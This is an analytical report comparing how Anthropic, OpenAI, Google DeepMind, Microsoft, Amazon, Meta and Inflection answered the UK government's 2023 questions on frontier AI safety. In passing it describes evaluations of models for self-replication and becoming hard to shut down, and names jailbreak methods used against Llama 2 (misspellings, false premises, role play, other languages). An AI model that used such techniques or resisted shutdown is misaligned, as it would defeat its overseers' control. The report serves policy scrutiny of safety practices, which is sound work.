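Anthropic was the only one of the three developers with a published scaling policy in October 2023, but OpenAI reported far more about what testers had found in its models, and Google DeepMind explained its security in much more detail.

### Anthropic

Anthropic answered with a short index page that links to nine others, one for each of the government's areas. Several of the answers are only a few paragraphs long. The answers on scaling and security depend on documents Anthropic had published elsewhere, so readers need those documents to learn what the company had promised.

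In its answer on responsible capability scaling, Anthropic summarised the safety levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Level 1 covers systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018. A level 2 model shows early signs of dangerous capabilities but adds little risk in practice. For example, it might give instructions for a biological weapon that are too unreliable to use, or that a search engine would also have found. Anthropic wrote that its model, Claude, appeared to be at this level. For level 3, it would compare the risk of catastrophic misuse with the risk that already exists from search engines or textbooks.

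The comparison with search engines keeps the company from treating a model as dangerous just because it repeats public information. It also makes the threshold hard to apply, because someone has to estimate how far an attacker could have got without the model. Anthropic does not explain in its summary how it would make that estimate.

During a pause, Anthropic could still use its strongest models from the previous level, including to develop safeguards for the next level. It argued that its promise to pause gave it a direct incentive to solve safety problems, because solving them would let it resume scaling. It hoped that competition would produce a "race to the top" if every frontier developer adopted the same standard.

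That incentive also gives a company a commercial reason to decide that its safeguards are adequate, since it can resume scaling only when they are. Anthropic does not discuss this drawback. The argument is more convincing if someone outside the company checks the decision, but outside verification was one of the RSP's weaker parts in IAPS's comparison with the government's guidance. The hoped-for race also required other companies to join, and Anthropic described its own adoption of the policy as unilateral.

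The policy covered only catastrophic risks, in which a model could directly cause large-scale devastation, either because someone misused it or because it acted against its designers' intentions. Until Anthropic defined level 4, a promise to pause if it lacked level 4 safeguards had little definite content.

Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* names two outside organisations that had tested its models. The Alignment Research Center checked the models for dangerous abilities, such as being able to gather resources, copy themselves and become hard to shut down. Stanford University's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models project ran them through the common set of tests it uses to compare models. A third organisation, which Anthropic does not name, had a contract to test for misuse relevant to national security.

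Anthropic gives no results from these tests. Secrecy is understandable for the national security work, since a list of what the model did well could help an attacker. It is less obvious why the company left out even a general finding from the Alignment Research Center, when OpenAI reported one from the same organisation. Anthropic acknowledged that reliable evaluations are difficult to build and called for more funding for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology so that a public body could do more of the work. It had also released some of its red-teaming data, including one dataset that other developers and researchers had downloaded hundreds of thousands of times.

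Anthropic's answer on vulnerabilities largely misses the government's question. The government defined this area as a way for outsiders to identify safety and security problems, but *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes a process for developers to warn one another about significant risks and share ways of reducing them. This process, which Anthropic was piloting with other companies, could be valuable because a method of getting past one model's safeguards may also work on another company's model. But a user or academic who found a problem with Claude would not learn from the page where to report it, whether Anthropic would reply or whether there was a reward.

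Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes automated systems, already in use, that track customers who break the company's rules and act when violations pass certain thresholds. Staff review difficult cases and regularly check for mistakes by the classifiers, the programs that sort content into permitted and harmful. Anthropic does not disclose the thresholds or the classifiers' error rates. It also promises to tell governments or other developers about sufficiently concerning violations on "other platforms". This limit is odd because Anthropic is best placed to see violations on its own platform. The document does not describe how Anthropic would withdraw a model that was causing serious harm.

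Anthropic's answer on security has even less detail. *Security controls including securing model weights* consists of three short paragraphs that call security a critical priority and refer readers to a blog post for the company's views and practices. That post appears to be Anthropic's *Frontier model security*, which is much more concrete. It recommends that nobody have permanent access to the most important computing environments. An employee who needs access would have to ask a colleague, give a business reason and accept a time limit, so a thief with one employee's password would still need to deceive a second person. Anthropic argues that even young AI companies without the resources of a large corporation can do this. It also recommends the US government's framework for secure software development.

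Anthropic's *Identifiers of AI-generated material* starts from the fact that Claude produced only text. The company's rules forbade customers to use Claude for disinformation or to present its output as a human's work, and banned political campaigning and lobbying as business uses. Classifiers checked users' prompts for violations. Such rules may deter some customers, but they do not help someone who receives a text find out where it came from. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it would add invisible watermarks to Claude's text to comply with European law. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026), the watermarking uses a version of a method Google DeepMind developed.

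### OpenAI

OpenAI published a single document, *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, much of which reports on its progress since the White House commitments of July 2023. For responsible capability scaling, OpenAI promised a policy that would set out how it tested and monitored frontier models, who would be accountable for decisions during development, and what it would do to prevent catastrophes. It planned to track risks from cyberattacks, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and models acting autonomously. It was also setting up a team called Preparedness to do the research and monitoring.

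OpenAI had chosen the right subjects for its policy but had not yet made the decisions that would give it force. It named no risk threshold, did not commit to pausing under any stated condition, and gave no date for finishing the policy. It explained that researchers' understanding of catastrophic risk was still early, so it would keep revising its assessment of how dangerous its current models were. That is a reason to expect thresholds to change over time, but a weaker reason for having none, because the government's paper allowed for provisional thresholds that companies would improve.

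The name of the promised policy has changed since OpenAI first published the document. In a post on 31 October 2023, So8res (Nate Soares) quoted the sentence in which OpenAI explains why it avoided the term "Responsible Scaling Policy". In his quotation, OpenAI calls its policy a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". The surviving copy has "Preparedness Framework" instead, in an otherwise identical sentence. Matthew Gray, who read the submissions with Soares, quoted a passage on controlling superhuman AI in the same post, and that passage also matches the surviving copy.

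OpenAI therefore changed the name after Soares and Gray read the document, probably to match the title under which it eventually released the policy. Neither its reason nor the date of the change is known. The matching passages suggest that OpenAI didn't rewrite the argument, but they are too short to rule out edits elsewhere.

OpenAI avoided the term "scaling" because better algorithms, as well as more computing power, can raise capabilities. Anthropic used the term, but a footnote to its submission defined scaling as increasing a system's capabilities through either computing power or algorithmic improvements, so both companies meant to cover the same developments.

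#### The Deployment Safety Board

While it worked on the new policy, OpenAI pointed to its existing Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with Microsoft. The board had to approve any decision by either company to deploy a model above a certain level of capability, and GPT-4 was the first such model. OpenAI noted that the board shared some features with responsible scaling policies, including a focus on the most capable systems and an emphasis on adversarial testing. The board also considered alignment, or whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

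On paper, a joint board is a stronger arrangement than a review inside one company, because people from a second company have to agree. But Microsoft, like OpenAI, could expect to benefit from a release. It was OpenAI's technology partner and the only other organisation to which OpenAI distributed the weights of its most powerful models.

OpenAI acknowledged that the board dealt with deployment and not with earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model of a certain size or capability. The board therefore offered no protection against the theft of a dangerous model before release, which was one of the government's reasons for covering training as well. OpenAI did not disclose the capability level that triggered a review, who sat on the board or what would happen if the two companies disagreed. It wrote that it had learned valuable lessons from the review of GPT-4 but did not describe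 them.

#### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI's most distinctive commitment was its Superalignment research team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Developers teach models to behave well partly by having people judge their answers, and OpenAI argued that this would fail for systems much smarter than their judges. The team aimed to solve this problem within four years by building an automated researcher of roughly human ability, then using a great deal of computing power to expand its work on alignment.

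OpenAI wrote that it planned to dedicate to this effort "20% of the compute we had secured by June 2023". ("Compute" means computing power.) The date limits the pledge considerably. If OpenAI's computing power later grew to five times its June 2023 level, the pledge would cover only 4 per cent of the new total. "Secured" might also include capacity that the company had ordered but not yet received. OpenAI did not give the quantity, say when the team would receive it or offer outsiders a way to check. Even so, this was one of the few statements in the three submissions that attached a number to future safety work, which makes it possible to ask later whether the company kept the pledge.

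Gray thought the four-year plan "wildly unrealistic" but preferred it to vaguer promises because OpenAI had acknowledged the problem and made a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. In his comments in So8res's post, he also asked for more such plans from other companies.

#### What testers found in GPT-4

OpenAI's document is strongest on model evaluations. OpenAI listed four kinds of frontier risk for which outsiders had tested GPT-4: help with weapons, increased cyber risk, risks from letting the model use tools, and self-replication. It reported findings on all but tool use.

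| Subject | How people tested GPT-4 | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons | Red teamers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines | Research took less time with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy |
| Software vulnerabilities | Outside security experts asked it to find flaws and write attacks | It could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks |
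| Social engineering (deceiving people to gain access) | Expert red teamers compared it with existing tools | It struggled to list targets and use recent information, but wrote realistic messages when given the right background |
| Self-replication | The Alignment Research Center tried early versions on a task | The early versions were ineffective |

OpenAI treated saved time as a risk because, in the weapons test, GPT-4 could find public information that was hard to locate and explain it in terms a non-expert would understand. OpenAI concluded that access to the model alone was not enough to let someone develop or acquire such a weapon. It did not give the number of questions or testers, so it is difficult to judge how reliable the comparison is.

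OpenAI reported that the Alignment Research Center had concluded, from preliminary experiments on early versions of GPT-4, that the model was unlikely to be able to replicate itself. That conclusion may well have been right, but further training or better tools could have improved the model's performance. This is why the government asks in its paper for a fresh assessment when a company makes such changes.

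OpenAI responded to the cyber tests by training GPT-4 to refuse malicious requests and expanding its monitoring. But readers cannot tell which result would have stopped the release. Without a threshold set beforehand, the company could decide how much the findings mattered after seeing them.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, before the White House commitments in July and the UK's request, so neither can have prompted these tests. OpenAI described its later tests of DALL-E 3, an image generator, as part of its work on those commitments. Red teamers tried to obtain diagrams and visual instructions for making weapons. They found minimal risk because the model was inaccurate on these subjects and refused some requests, and an attacker would still need to obtain the materials.

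#### The remaining answers

OpenAI met the government's request for public information about models mainly through its system cards, documents that explain what affects a system's behaviour. It had published them for GPT-4 and DALL-E 2 before July, and later published them for DALL-E 3 and GPT-4's image-reading abilities. It did not propose to tell any government about a model before training it, although the UK government asks for this in its paper.

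OpenAI offered rewards to people who found security flaws, from $200 for minor findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones. It describes the scheme as covering security vulnerabilities and does not mention rewards for reporting jailbreaks or biased behaviour, which the government also wanted outsiders to report. OpenAI had also started a working group in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it had formed with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The group was designing a confidential way for developers to tell one another about dangerous capabilities they had discovered.

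Gray doubted whether comparing maximum rewards was useful, since a company that left out the figure might be offering more. The same caution applies to much of this exercise. Specific answers are easier to check than general ones, but whether a company publishes a figure is only loosely related to how safe its practices are.

OpenAI's answer on misuse was general. The company investigated suspicious activity, examined reports from others and used what it learned to change its policies and systems. It gave no figures for abuse or response times, and did not describe a procedure for withdrawing a model. Its answer on security was more specific. OpenAI kept its most powerful models' weights within OpenAI and Microsoft, and let everyone else use the models through an API. Outside auditors checked its security programme, and it paid for penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in.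 It had also set aside $1 million for grants on using AI in cyber defence.

OpenAI's submission covered identifying AI-generated images, sound and video, but had no proposal for text, the main output of ChatGPT. The company was internally testing a classifier designed to recognise pictures made by DALL-E 3, and was still comparing this method with watermarks and with labels stored in files. Almost three years later, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that OpenAI's watermarking still focused mainly on images and audio.

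OpenAI's answer on training data gave useful detail on copyright and privacy but little on danger. OpenAI got its data from the public internet, from other organisations under licence, and from its users and human trainers. Website owners could block its data-collecting program, and artists could fill in a form to keep their images out of future image generators. OpenAI also filtered the data, and its examples of what it removed were hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that collect personal information. The government's main concern in this area was data that might increase a model's dangerous capabilities, and none of these examples is close to that. OpenAI also did not mention letting independent auditors examine the data.

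### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) is much longer than OpenAI's document. It is also harder to assess because it mixes the company's own practices with those of its parent, Google. Much of what it says about security and vulnerabilities describes what Google had been doing across its products for years. That experience was relevant, but practices that protect an email service do not necessarily address the particular dangers of a frontier model.

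Google DeepMind's existing review began when researchers proposed to develop or update a model. A team checked whether the model might pose ethical or safety risks. If so, the team worked with the developers on a standard assessment of its risks, benefits and planned safeguards, which was updated during development. Important models also underwent a set of evaluations. A council of senior Google DeepMind leaders then used the assessment and the evaluation results to recommend whether the project should continue, and on what conditions. By the time of the summit, the council had met regularly for more than five years.

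Google DeepMind's review process was better suited to problems the company already knew how to test for than to catastrophic risk. Its evaluations of released language models concentrated on harmful content, fairness and inclusion. It was still developing tests for biosecurity, cybersecurity, manipulation, and a model's ability to copy and adapt itself. In October 2023 the company's council could therefore have had good evidence that a chatbot was biased but very little about whether it could help someone attack a computer network.

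Google's AI Principles, introduced in 2018, guided these decisions. The principles ruled out uses including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. For other technologies with a material risk of harm, Google promised to proceed only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, which it would judge case by case rather than against a threshold set in advance.

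#### The scheme for future models

Google DeepMind was exploring a scheme that would sort its next generation of models into risk categories, from low-risk models that its current processes could handle to models that needed extra protection. Each category would have its own recommended mitigations.

1. Before training, the company forecasts how well the new model will perform. It compares the forecast with similar models that have already been through the process, allows a margin for error and assigns the new model a category.
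2. During training, staff check that the model is not performing significantly better than they predicted. For some categories, safeguards may apply already at this stage.
3. When training ends, the company applies the safeguards that belong to the original category.
4. If the developers want looser safeguards, they submit the model to an expert committee. The committee considers evaluations, red teaming and specialist guidance on each type of risk, and can change the category if the evidence supports it.

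Suppose that there were four categories, and that the company expected a new model to be slightly better than an earlier one in category 2. Because the forecast might be wrong, it could place the new model in category 3. Once training was complete, category 3 safeguards would apply even if nobody had yet found anything dangerous. The developers would have to persuade the committee that category 2 was enough. (Google DeepMind did not say how many categories it had in mind; the numbers here are only an illustration.)

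This design is attractive because it puts the burden of proof on those who want fewer safeguards. The government and all three companies recognised, in different ways, that tests of dangerous capabilities were unreliable. If a company adds protection only when a test detects danger, a test that misses something leaves the model unprotected. Under Google DeepMind's scheme, safeguards based on the forecast would already be in place, so a missed capability would do harm mainly if the committee relied on the same poor test to relax them.

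The forecast is the weak point. Elsewhere in its submission, Google DeepMind warns that advanced models may have "emergent capabilities" that developers did not intend and could not easily predict, and that people sometimes discover them only after a model is widely available. A model's general performance could match the forecast closely while its ability to write cyberattacks rose much further than anyone expected. Step 2 would not detect this unless staff also tested for that ability during training. The company does not explain whether it would stop the run, move the model to a higher category or do something else if a model exceeded its forecast.

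For riskier models, Google DeepMind suggested strict information security, internal review before anyone extended the model's abilities, and disclosure to "appropriate stakeholders". It also suggested tracking where people were using a model and its derivatives, so that it could return to an earlier version. This last measure is close to the government's request for rapid withdrawal. But Google DeepMind described all of these as measures it "may" recommend, and gave no example of a capability that would put a model in a particular category. Every company policy that METR compared in August 2024 used capability thresholds, which Google DeepMind had not yet set by October 2023.

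The company did not promise to pause, either. It wrote that it was "restrained and cautious" when evidence was scarce and uncertainty high, which could justify a pause but would not require one. It thought the models of the time were unlikely to need the new methods, and argued that frontier developers should eventually follow a shared process. It did not say when its own process would be ready.

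#### Testing and reporting

Google DeepMind was unusually frank about why safety thresholds are hard to set. It pointed out that deciding what score makes a model "safe enough" is a value judgement that has to be made legitimately. It also warned that a test may become less informative once developers work towards a good score. Some evaluations would have to take place in a biological laboratory or with real customers, where there are legal and practical obstacles. These difficulties help explain the cautious scheme above, but if choosing thresholds is as much an ethical decision as a technical one, leaving it to the developer is harder to defend.

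Google DeepMind's developers ran some tests to improve a model. Its internal assurance teams used different tests, which they kept from the developers so that a model could not simply be tuned to pass them. Outside specialists then looked for problems that Google had not considered. The company was also giving selected researchers access to one of its leading models, and mentioned such access among its projects with the UK's taskforce. Unlike OpenAI, it reported no results from tests for dangerous capabilities.

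Google DeepMind's answer on information sharing is mostly about publishing research and documenting models for customers. Google staff had helped create model cards, short documents that describe a model's uses and limits. The company had published them for several of its own models and was considering what to add for frontier systems. It also pointed out that it and Google had together produced the largest share of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2022, which does little to answer a question about giving governments a clearer view of new models. Like OpenAI, it did not offer to tell officials before a large training run.

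#### Vulnerabilities, misuse and security

Google had extended its reward scheme for reporting vulnerabilities to cover AI, and Google DeepMind suggested that such schemes could deal with more than ordinary security flaws. Its examples included new jailbreaks, biased behaviour and a system helping a user to assemble a biological weapon. Its answer was closer to the government's wide definition of a vulnerability than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Google had also let hackers attack its models that summer at DEF CON, a large security conference.

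All three companies described an early-stage process for warning one another about dangerous capabilities, probably the same one. Anthropic called it a pilot, OpenAI referred to a working group in the Frontier Model Forum, and Google DeepMind wrote that the Forum's members had "begun to scope" a possible process. Google DeepMind added that some members had found capabilities and mitigations in an area of security concern, which they were considering as a case study.

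Google DeepMind's account of misuse monitoring is less convincing. Staff followed social media, news and other public sources for signs of new threats. Bard, Google's chatbot, had filters, warnings that it could be wrong and a button for reporting bad answers. As another example of monitoring after release, Google DeepMind described tracking the use of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. It reported more than a million users and potential research savings of trillions of dollars. In the post by So8res, Gray objected that this measured the system's benefits. Safety monitoring would also check whether anyone was using it to design harmful proteins, which Google DeepMind did not address. His criticism is fair, though the company's list of reportable vulnerabilities shows that it had considered such dangers.

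Google's size helped most with security. Google DeepMind trained and stored its models on Google's own infrastructure, which security staff monitored around the clock. One team dealt specifically with threats from insiders, which the government had asked companies to take particular care over. Google used a "zero-trust" design, in which people and devices have to prove they are allowed to access a system even from inside the company's network. Several red teams attacked Google's products and infrastructure to find weaknesses, and other staff kept a central record of the flaws and how long they took to fix.

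The company was also strengthening its defences against the theft of model weights, which it recognised could spread dangerous capabilities irreversibly. But it did not say how capable an attacker its systems could resist, or whether it protected its most advanced models more than others. The government had not asked for a specific standard in its paper, which partly explains the gap.

#### Generated material, research and data

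Google DeepMind described more work on identifying AI-generated material than Anthropic or OpenAI did. In August 2023 it had released a trial version of SynthID, which places an invisible watermark in images, to some of Google's cloud customers. It acknowledged that extreme changes to an image could defeat the tool. It had also trained a classifier to recognise speech from AudioLM, one of its own models, with 98.6 per cent accuracy. That figure applies only to that model's speech and gives little idea of how the classifier would perform on recordings of unknown origin. The company was also considering storing a digital fingerprint of each output for later comparison, much as the government had suggested.

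Google DeepMind's answer on research covered work ranging from making models more robust to studying how they might manipulate people. Google had announced a $20 million fund for outside institutions studying responsible AI. Google DeepMind did not commit a share of its computing power or set a deadline for solving a particular safety problem, so it cannot be judged against a 

specific target like OpenAI's 20 per cent.

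The long final chapter, "AI for Good", describes using AI to predict protein structures, control nuclear fusion experiments and reduce the energy needed to cool Google's data centres by 40 per cent. Benefits matter in deciding whether to release a model, but Google DeepMind does not weigh them in this chapter against the risks of any particular frontier system.

The answer on data describes a procedure in which a research team that wants to use a dataset sends a request to a dedicated data team. Specialists in ethics, security and law, among others, help review the data's source, contents and licence terms. They may require changes, such as removing material to comply with the law. If they approve the request, the data team stores and catalogues the data and controls who can use it, while the teams involved keep records of the review.

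Google DeepMind describes a clearer chain of responsibility than OpenAI does, and it covers the data used for frontier models. Google DeepMind does not explain whether reviewers look for information that could make a model more dangerous, such as detailed work on pathogens. It also keeps the records inside the company. Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI adopted the government's suggestion that independent auditors examine training data.

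## What Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Inflection submitted

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Inflection had no scaling policies of their own, and none promised to write one. They reported more about security, customer products and the commitments they had made in Washington. Amazon reproduced the government's questions above its answers, so readers can compare what officials asked with what the companies discussed.

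### The government's questions

The copy of Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) in the AGORA archive has nine headings, each followed by a request from officials to "share" or "describe" the company's practices. Misuse monitoring is fifth, security sixth and identifiers of AI-generated material seventh. Meta used the same order, and Google DeepMind's leftover cross-references match this numbering. Donelan therefore very probably asked about nine areas, and Google DeepMind's "7 areas" looks like a mistake. None of the nine requests mentions publication, although a covering letter might have.

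On responsible capability scaling, officials asked for any "draft or enacted" policy that a company used to manage the development and deployment of increasingly capable systems, so a company without a finished policy could have sent a draft. They asked each company to include "the conditions under which you'd consider it unsafe to continue", or those under which it would tell others, such as governments, about the risk.

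Some of the other requests were narrower than the government's later paper. Officials mentioned privacy, copyright and bias in the request on training data, but not data that might make a model more dangerous. They also didn't mention independent auditors, apart from the word "audit" in the heading. This partly excuses OpenAI and Google DeepMind for leaving both subjects out of their answers. In the request on AI-generated material, officials invited companies to describe their acceptable use rules as well as any watermarks, which explains why Anthropic wrote about its rules for customers.

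### Microsoft

Microsoft sent a 24-page document with 77 footnotes, many of them links to its existing policies and product pages. Alongside its answers, it listed commitments it had made in July, some of them independently of the White House. It also used the vocabulary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose AI risk framework divides the work into mapping, measuring, managing and governing.

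On capability scaling, Microsoft relied on OpenAI, which was developing its frontier models on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's "in-progress Risk-Informed Development Policy" and asked them to read the two companies' submissions together. The archived web version of Microsoft's submission calls the policy a "Responsible Development Policy". The reference led only to OpenAI's promise of a policy, with no thresholds. Elsewhere in its submission, Microsoft mentioned that it might train models itself, and OpenAI's policy would not obviously apply to those.

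Microsoft gave more detail about the Deployment Safety Board it ran with OpenAI. They set up its processes in 2021 and agreed capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or later deployment. Staff recorded how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including the results of adversarial tests and outside evaluations "as appropriate". The board had reviewed several frontier models in this way. Microsoft then did its own review of each product built on a model to check that the additional safeguards worked.

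Microsoft did not publish the board's thresholds. Crossing one started a discussion, after which the board could approve the model on whatever terms it thought sufficient. The government's paper instead asks companies to decide in advance what safeguards each threshold requires.

The most surprising part of Microsoft's scaling answer was its support for a globally coordinated licensing system for highly capable models. Licensing would cover both development and deployment, and regulators would regularly assess how well companies' practices worked. This went well beyond what the British government was proposing. A regulator that could refuse a licence would have a power over developers that no outsider had under the voluntary policies. Microsoft could probably bear the cost of a licence more easily than a small competitor could, but licensing would still constrain Microsoft too.

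Microsoft mostly described how it tested its products. Before the limited preview of Bing Chat, its chatbot based partly on GPT-4, specialists attacked the system while others looked for problems that could arise in innocent use. They repeated their attempts because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Microsoft also limited the number of exchanges in a session to keep conversations from drifting, and it repeated its measurements whenever it changed the product or a safeguard.

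The measures Microsoft described included whether a chatbot's answer was relevant and whether a source supported it. These help catch a search assistant that invents facts, but they reveal little about whether the underlying model could help someone carry out a serious attack. Microsoft was preparing to have independent experts test any highly capable models of its own for dangerous capabilities, including in biosecurity and cybersecurity, but it reported no results from such tests.

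#### Security and misuse

Microsoft's security answer was much more detailed. The company encrypted model weights in storage and, "where applicable", while moving them between systems, and applied stricter controls to highly capable models. Its data centres had outer and inner perimeters. Employees with an approved reason to enter received access for a limited time, and Microsoft analysed the access records for unusual behaviour. Microsoft's developers had to consider how someone might attack a product before releasing it, and the company had updated this requirement to cover threats specific to AI.

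Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues called these controls excellent but wanted a stronger commitment to protecting model weights, for example by requiring several people to authorise access. Encryption does little to stop an employee who already has permission to read the weights. Requiring a second person's approval, which Anthropic also recommended, would be a better defence.

In October 2023 Microsoft started paying outsiders up to $15,000 for reporting flaws in its AI products, beginning with Bing. Its highest reward for flaws in other software was $250,000. Microsoft also published a scale for judging the severity of AI vulnerabilities, so researchers could see which problems it considered urgent.

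Microsoft had helped develop an open standard to identify AI-generated images by attaching a cryptographically sealed record of origin to the file. The company was also investigating digital fingerprints for this purpose.

Microsoft's answer on misuse consisted mostly of references to other sections. Its most specific detail, given in a footnote, was that the Azure OpenAI service stored customers' prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse, unless Microsoft had approved a customer's request to opt out. Microsoft said it regularly tested its incident response plans, but did not mention withdrawing a model.

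### Amazon

Amazon wrote as both a developer of its own models and a seller of other companies' models. Its Titan language models were available in preview to selected customers. Through a service called Bedrock, it also sold access to models from several other developers, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2.

On capability scaling, Amazon explained how it judged whether Titan added to existing risks. Staff considered how people might use or attack the model, and red teams tested it. They then compared the danger with what a malicious person could do with only internet access. Amazon concluded that Titan posed no additional safety risk by this standard. It did not describe the tasks it used for the comparison or give any results.

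Amazon may well have been right about Titan, but officials had asked when it would consider a model unsafe. It did not explain what it would do if a later model failed the same comparison. Instead it listed three problems for researchers to solve:

- agreeing how to define and measure a capability;
- understanding when a capability actually creates risk;
- finding ways to "provably" limit how an AI system uses its capabilities.

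These difficulties are real, and the second is a fair criticism of policies that treat every gain in ability as a gain in danger. But proof that limits will hold is a very high standard, and Amazon could have set a provisional threshold without it. Amazon named no condition for stopping and gave no sign that it was preparing a policy.

#### Data centres

Amazon's submission was strongest on physical security. Amazon assessed the threats to a data centre before building it, and designed and tested controls against them. Only screened employees in certain jobs could enter. Anyone who did not work there every day had to apply with a business reason, and successful applicants got time-limited access to only the part of the building their work required. Amazon recorded every entry, and security centres around the world monitored access day and night.

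Similar rules applied to software. No engineer could add code without another engineer inspecting it, and a security team attacked each new service before release to find weaknesses. Amazon also employed former law enforcement officers to investigate possible misbehaviour by its staff. It confirmed that these protections covered Titan's weights, but did not claim to give them any special treatment. The two-person rule applied to code changes, so it would not necessarily stop one authorised employee from copying a model.

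Amazon's one firm condition for holding back a product was that it would not launch a service until it had dealt with every significant security risk its reviewers had found. The government was asking for a comparable rule about dangerous capabilities. A service with no significant security flaws can still give customers a model that is too dangerous to use.

#### Reporting and outside audit

Officials had asked Amazon what information it shared about its models, with whom and for what purpose. Amazon replied that it was preparing an "AI Service Card" for Titan. Amazon used these cards to tell customers what a service was for, where it performed poorly, how it was designed and how to use it well. Amazon mentioned no process for telling governments about a new model, although officials had listed government first among those who might need such information.

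Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues criticised Amazon for not considering more sharing with governments or committing to outside audits. They also found no mention of risk management or model cards. Those last two criticisms are too strong for the archived text, in which Amazon discusses risk management several times and promises a document that serves much the same purpose as a model card. The reviewers also called Amazon's response "quite short", but the archived text is long, so they may have read a different version.

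Independent assessors checked the security of Amazon's cloud services, and outside companies helped test its models. But Amazon did not offer to let auditors examine the training data for its Titan model or verify its conclusion that the model added no risk.

#### Misuse and research

Amazon said it monitored Bedrock for misuse without storing users' prompts or the models' answers, whereas Microsoft kept prompts for 30 days. Automatic filters checked prompts and answers, but no employee reviewed them. Amazon could look for patterns in the filters' results, ask customers how they were using the service and suspend those who broke the rules. Amazon's approach protected customers' privacy better than Microsoft's, but it left investigators with less evidence if someone had divided a harmful project into many requests that each looked innocent. Officials had asked how well the monitoring worked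 and how quickly companies responded to problems, and Amazon gave no figures for either.

Most of the research Amazon described was about fairness. Amazon and the US National Science Foundation had jointly funded a three-year, $20 million programme on the subject, which had led to 283 publications. All five recent papers Amazon chose as examples dealt with bias, fairness or privacy. It also funded some work on the security of generative AI, but described no research on severe misuse or loss of control.

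### Meta

Meta published its submission as a web page. Four of its nine answers included nearly the same passage, which described the White House commitments as an important first step and an emerging consensus about things Meta had been doing for years. In its answer on capability scaling, Meta gave this passage instead of a policy. Meta added that the commitments struck "a reasonable balance" between present concerns and future risks, and that it looked forward to exploring further changes at the summit.

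Officials had asked when Meta would consider it unsafe to continue. Meta more disputed the question than answered it, replying in effect that its existing commitments were adequate for now. That view was defensible in 2023, but the July commitments contained no capability thresholds, so officials could not tell from them what Meta would do with a dangerous model.

#### The case for open weights

Meta argued for open release in its answer on vulnerabilities. It wrote that it had released more than a thousand models and software frameworks over the previous decade, and that this had helped both the company and outside developers build safer systems. It argued that thousands of people working on an open system could find potential risks sooner and work to reduce them. It said people from universities, charities and other organisations could also help ensure that models behaved "in the ways that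 we as a society expect". Meta accepted that open licences were not appropriate for every model or technology.

The strongest part of the argument is about finding flaws. Researchers with a model's weights can study it in ways an API does not allow, and they do not need the developer's permission to continue. The government partly agreed, limiting the point to "low-risk" models.

Flaws are harder to fix in an open model than in a closed one, because anyone who wants a dangerous ability can keep the old version after Meta releases a safer one. Meta did not address this difference or explain how it would decide that a model was unsuitable for open release.

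#### What a developer can no longer do

Several of the practices in the government's paper depend on the developer running the model itself. Once the weights are public, other people can run the model on their own computers, and the developer can no longer:

- filter their requests and the model's answers;
- check their identity or block those who behave suspiciously;
- inspect the data they use to fine-tune the model;
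- keep a searchable database of everything the model produces;
- withdraw the model or return everyone to an earlier version.

Securing weights against theft also loses its purpose once they are published, since anyone can obtain them. Meta therefore promised to secure only unreleased weights, which it would treat as valuable intellectual property and restrict to employees who needed them. These protections would last only until Meta chose to publish the weights, and it had given no criteria for that decision.

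A developer that releases a model's weights can still test the model beforehand, check its training data, document its limits and accept reports of problems. Meta had done some of each with Llama 2, and the model's licence prohibited certain uses. Cloud companies can also restore some of the lost controls for their own customers. Microsoft had switched on its content filter by default for the Llama 2 models on its platform, but anyone who downloaded the weights and ran them elsewhere could avoid the filter.

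Meta's entire answer on monitoring for misuse was "See response above." In that response, Meta made the case for open release and listed several ways to report bugs, harmful output and breaches of the Llama 2 licence. These channels might bring some problems to Meta's attention, but people using a model to plan a crime are unlikely to use them.

Open release does not fully explain Meta's short answer, because Meta also ran its own AI assistant, which it could monitor much as OpenAI monitored ChatGPT. In its answer on data, Meta said that automated systems and employees reviewed people's interactions with its AI, partly to protect personal information and improve performance. It could have said whether these reviews also looked for dangerous misuse.

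#### Tests of Llama 2

Meta was more forthcoming about model evaluations. Employees, contractors and outside companies had tested Llama 2 for problems ranging from criminal planning to bad medical advice. They tried to get past its safeguards with methods such as misspelt requests, false premises, role play and languages other than English. Meta had also submitted the model to the public red-teaming event at DEF CON, where more than 2,500 hackers tested several companies' systems.

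Meta reported the most relevant result in a single sentence. It had tested whether its models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and said the findings were "marginal and were mitigated". Its submission did not describe the tests or the mitigations. Marginal findings are reassuring if the tests were good, but the mitigations are less reassuring for an open model, since users may undo them.

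Meta gave unusually exact figures for its training data. It had trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from public sources, then fine-tuned it with public instruction data and more than a million examples labelled by people. It had left out Meta users' data and certain websites that held a lot of personal information, though it had trained the models behind its new consumer features partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts. These details answered the officials' question about privacy, but Meta did not mention searching the data for dangerous knowledge.

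### Inflection

AGORA dates Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety (Inflection)* (2023) to 30 October. If that is right, the policy came three days after the government's announcement of 27 October. Neither the government nor Inflection explained the delay. Inflection still answered before the summit, where, according to the UK Government, it joined the session on safety testing on 2 November.

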